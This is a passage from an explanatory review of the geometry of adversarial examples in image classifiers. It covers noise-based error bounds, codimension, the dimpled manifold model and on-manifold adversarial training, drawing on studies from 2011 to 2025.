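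This limit does not carry over directly to images, which vary far more in some directions than in others. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed two hypothetical error sets, each by cutting the input space with a plane. The first plane cut across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. Its error set contained 1 per cent of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. The second plane cut across a direction with little variation, as in boundary tilting. Its error set contained only 0.01 per cent of the digits, but the average distance was 0.084. An ordinary convolutional network had a test error of 0.7 per cent and an average distance of 1.3. Its error rate therefore does not rule out a much more robust MNIST classifier with the same accuracy.

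*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a suitable method can classify the spheres almost perfectly and robustly from a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. If two points count as neighbours when the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, a new point on the inner sphere has all the inner training points as neighbours, while a point on the outer sphere has none. Small perturbations do not change this. The errors that Gilmer and colleagues found therefore reflect both what their networks learned from the data and the geometry of the spheres.

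### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to photographs by measuring errors on noisy copies of test images. In a linear classifier, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel also has standard deviation σ in the direction of the boundary. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function, and so

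d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1 per cent error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of 5.54. A few errors at that distance therefore imply an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1 per cent and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased both the noise level and the distance. Training on noisy images did too, but it had less effect on the distance.

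A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related limit for any classifier, linear or not. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is μ, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is from the noisy copies, not the clean image, so a classifier could still have no error near the clean image. For example, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than a normally trained network but did no better under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its strongly nonlinear response.

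Noisy images lie off the data manifold, so better accuracy on them does not imply better accuracy on clean images. One network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images altered in other ways. When contrast was severely altered, the adversarially trained network classified 55 per cent of images correctly, compared with 86 per cent for the normally trained one.

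### Codimension and the tube around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that the spheres leave out an important source of adversarial examples, high codimension. A manifold's codimension is the number of independent directions that leave it. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions, so its codimension is only 1. When the codimension is high, a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still have adversarial examples all around it.

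Many small slopes off the manifold can add up to a large one. Suppose a linear classifier has a slope of 1 along a line of data, a slope of 0.1 in each direction off the line, and a margin of 1. The L2 distance to the nearest label change is 0.995 with one direction off the line, 0.34 with 778, and 0.1 with 10,000, although the test error is the same in all three cases.

To be robust at radius ε, a classifier must be right everywhere in the tube of points within ε of the manifold. Adversarial training covers only the balls around the training points, which may leave most of the tube uncovered. If balls of radius 0.5 are to cover every point within 0.4 of a line, the training points can be at most 0.6 apart, because halfway between them the balls must still reach 0.4 to the side. For a flat ten-dimensional manifold shaped like a cube of side 1, a regular grid with the same coverage needs about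 60 million points.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar inefficiency, assuming that training guarantees correct labels only inside the balls. A real network may also label points outside them correctly. They show that a nearest-neighbour classifier does this, so it needs fewer examples than training in balls. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), replaces the balls with regions whose shape depends on the positions of the other training points. It reports the best robustness of its time on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

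They also prove that the best boundary depends on the norm. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the boundary that stays farthest from both in L2 is 0.15 away from each. The boundary that stays farthest from both in L∞ comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in L2. A network with the best possible L∞ robustness can therefore have poor L2 robustness without having overfitted.

### The dimpled manifold model

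Codimension explains why slopes off the manifold matter but not why training produces them. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training has two phases. First, the boundary between two classes quickly moves close to the whole data manifold. Then it slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. They observed both phases in a small network trained on points on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three.

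On this account, the network develops a steep slope across the manifold because shallow dimples are easier to form than deep ones. Because of this slope, every image has an adversarial example close by, just off the manifold. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from the manifold instead of towards images of the other class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes. Shamir and colleagues expect this to make training harder and reduce accuracy somewhat. They also offer a geometric explanation of why networks can learn from the seemingly mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues.

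A simple example raises a problem for this explanation. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis and the classifier is h(x₁) + v·x₂. Where h is 1 or −1, the boundary is 1/v below or above the axis, so a large v makes the dimples shallow. But x₂ is zero for all the data, so v has no effect on the training loss and does not make h easier to learn. In a network trained on such data, the gradient with respect to every first-layer weight on x₂ is zero. Without weight decay, these weights keep their random starting values. A slope perpendicular to the manifold can therefore be left over from initialization and need not have helped the network fit the data.

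The dimpled manifold model also cannot explain the errors on the spheres, because those errors lie on the manifold and the model attributes adversarial examples to small steps off it. The perturbations that Stutz and colleagues measured were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, which fits the model, but a random direction in pixel space would be almost as close to perpendicular.

### Smoothing along the manifold or across it

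If only the slope along the manifold affects test error, smoothing in those directions should help accuracy more than smoothing throughout a norm ball. In 2011 Salah Rifai and colleagues tested this with the manifold tangent classifier. Like Tangent Prop, it penalizes the network's slope along directions that stay on the manifold, but it learns these directions from data instead of taking them from the user. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, with a penalty that makes the compressed code insensitive to most changes in the input. The input directions that still change the code are used to estimate the manifold's tangents. The classifier had a test error of 0.81 per cent on MNIST, close to the 0.78 per cent that Goodfellow and colleagues later reached with adversarial training in a norm ball. The networks differed in other ways, so this comparison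 does not show which kind of smoothing is better.

In 2019, Bing Yu and colleagues combined both kinds of smoothing in tangent-normal adversarial regularization, which applies the penalty of virtual adversarial training once to perturbations along an estimated manifold and once to perturbations perpendicular to it. They designed it for tasks with few labelled images. The first penalty spreads labels along the manifold, and the second makes the classifier less sensitive to noise that moves images off it.

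Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold training is a more direct test of smoothing along the manifold. They trained classifiers on the worst latent perturbation of each training image and compared the classifiers' test errors with those from normal training.

| Dataset | Source of the manifold | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | exact | large gain, especially with few images |
| FONTS | one VAE-GAN per class | most of the gain remained |
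| EMNIST | one VAE-GAN per class | smaller gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | one VAE-GAN per class | little gain |
| FONTS and EMNIST | one VAE-GAN for all classes | slight loss |

They also trained on the worst-case shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image, which needs no generative model. This restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST and worked better than applying the same transformations at random, so the benefit did not come only from the extra variety of images. As in Nøkland's experiments with whitened images, how much smoothing helped depended on its direction.

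### How accurate the model of the manifold has to be

The last row of the table shows the most serious failure of an approximate manifold. When a single decoder covers all classes, a small change in the latent code can turn one character into another, and the classifier is then trained on the new character with the old label. Separate decoders for each class reduce this risk but can still produce unrealistic images, especially of faces. Errors on such images are off the true manifold, so correcting them won't necessarily improve test accuracy.

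The finding that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold depends less on these models. The exact manifold is known for FONTS, and on EMNIST a rough estimate from neighbouring images gave the same result. The link between on-manifold robustness and test error depends much more on the models, which is why the link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST than on FONTS.

Defences that use a generative model to move inputs onto a learned manifold face a related problem, because they help only if the classifier is correct on that manifold. DefenseGAN tries to remove a perturbation by replacing the input with a similar image from a generative model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that other researchers broke it by searching the generator's own manifold for worst-case images.

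Diffusion models produce far more realistic images than the VAE-GANs of 2018. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of diffusion models trained without labels. These classifiers somewhat resisted ordinary adversarial examples without adversarial training, but the best adversarially trained networks had higher clean and robust accuracy. A model that has learned the distribution of images can therefore provide features that are less sensitive to small perturbations, though this result does not show whether on-manifold robustness follows test error on photographs.

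Wu, Song and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training on images generated by a diffusion model. This is closer to on-manifold training, because the images are new samples from a learned approximation of the manifold. But they were sampled at random, without a search for images the classifier gets wrong. On FONTS and EMNIST, training on worst-case latent perturbations improved test accuracy, while training on random ones was not effective.
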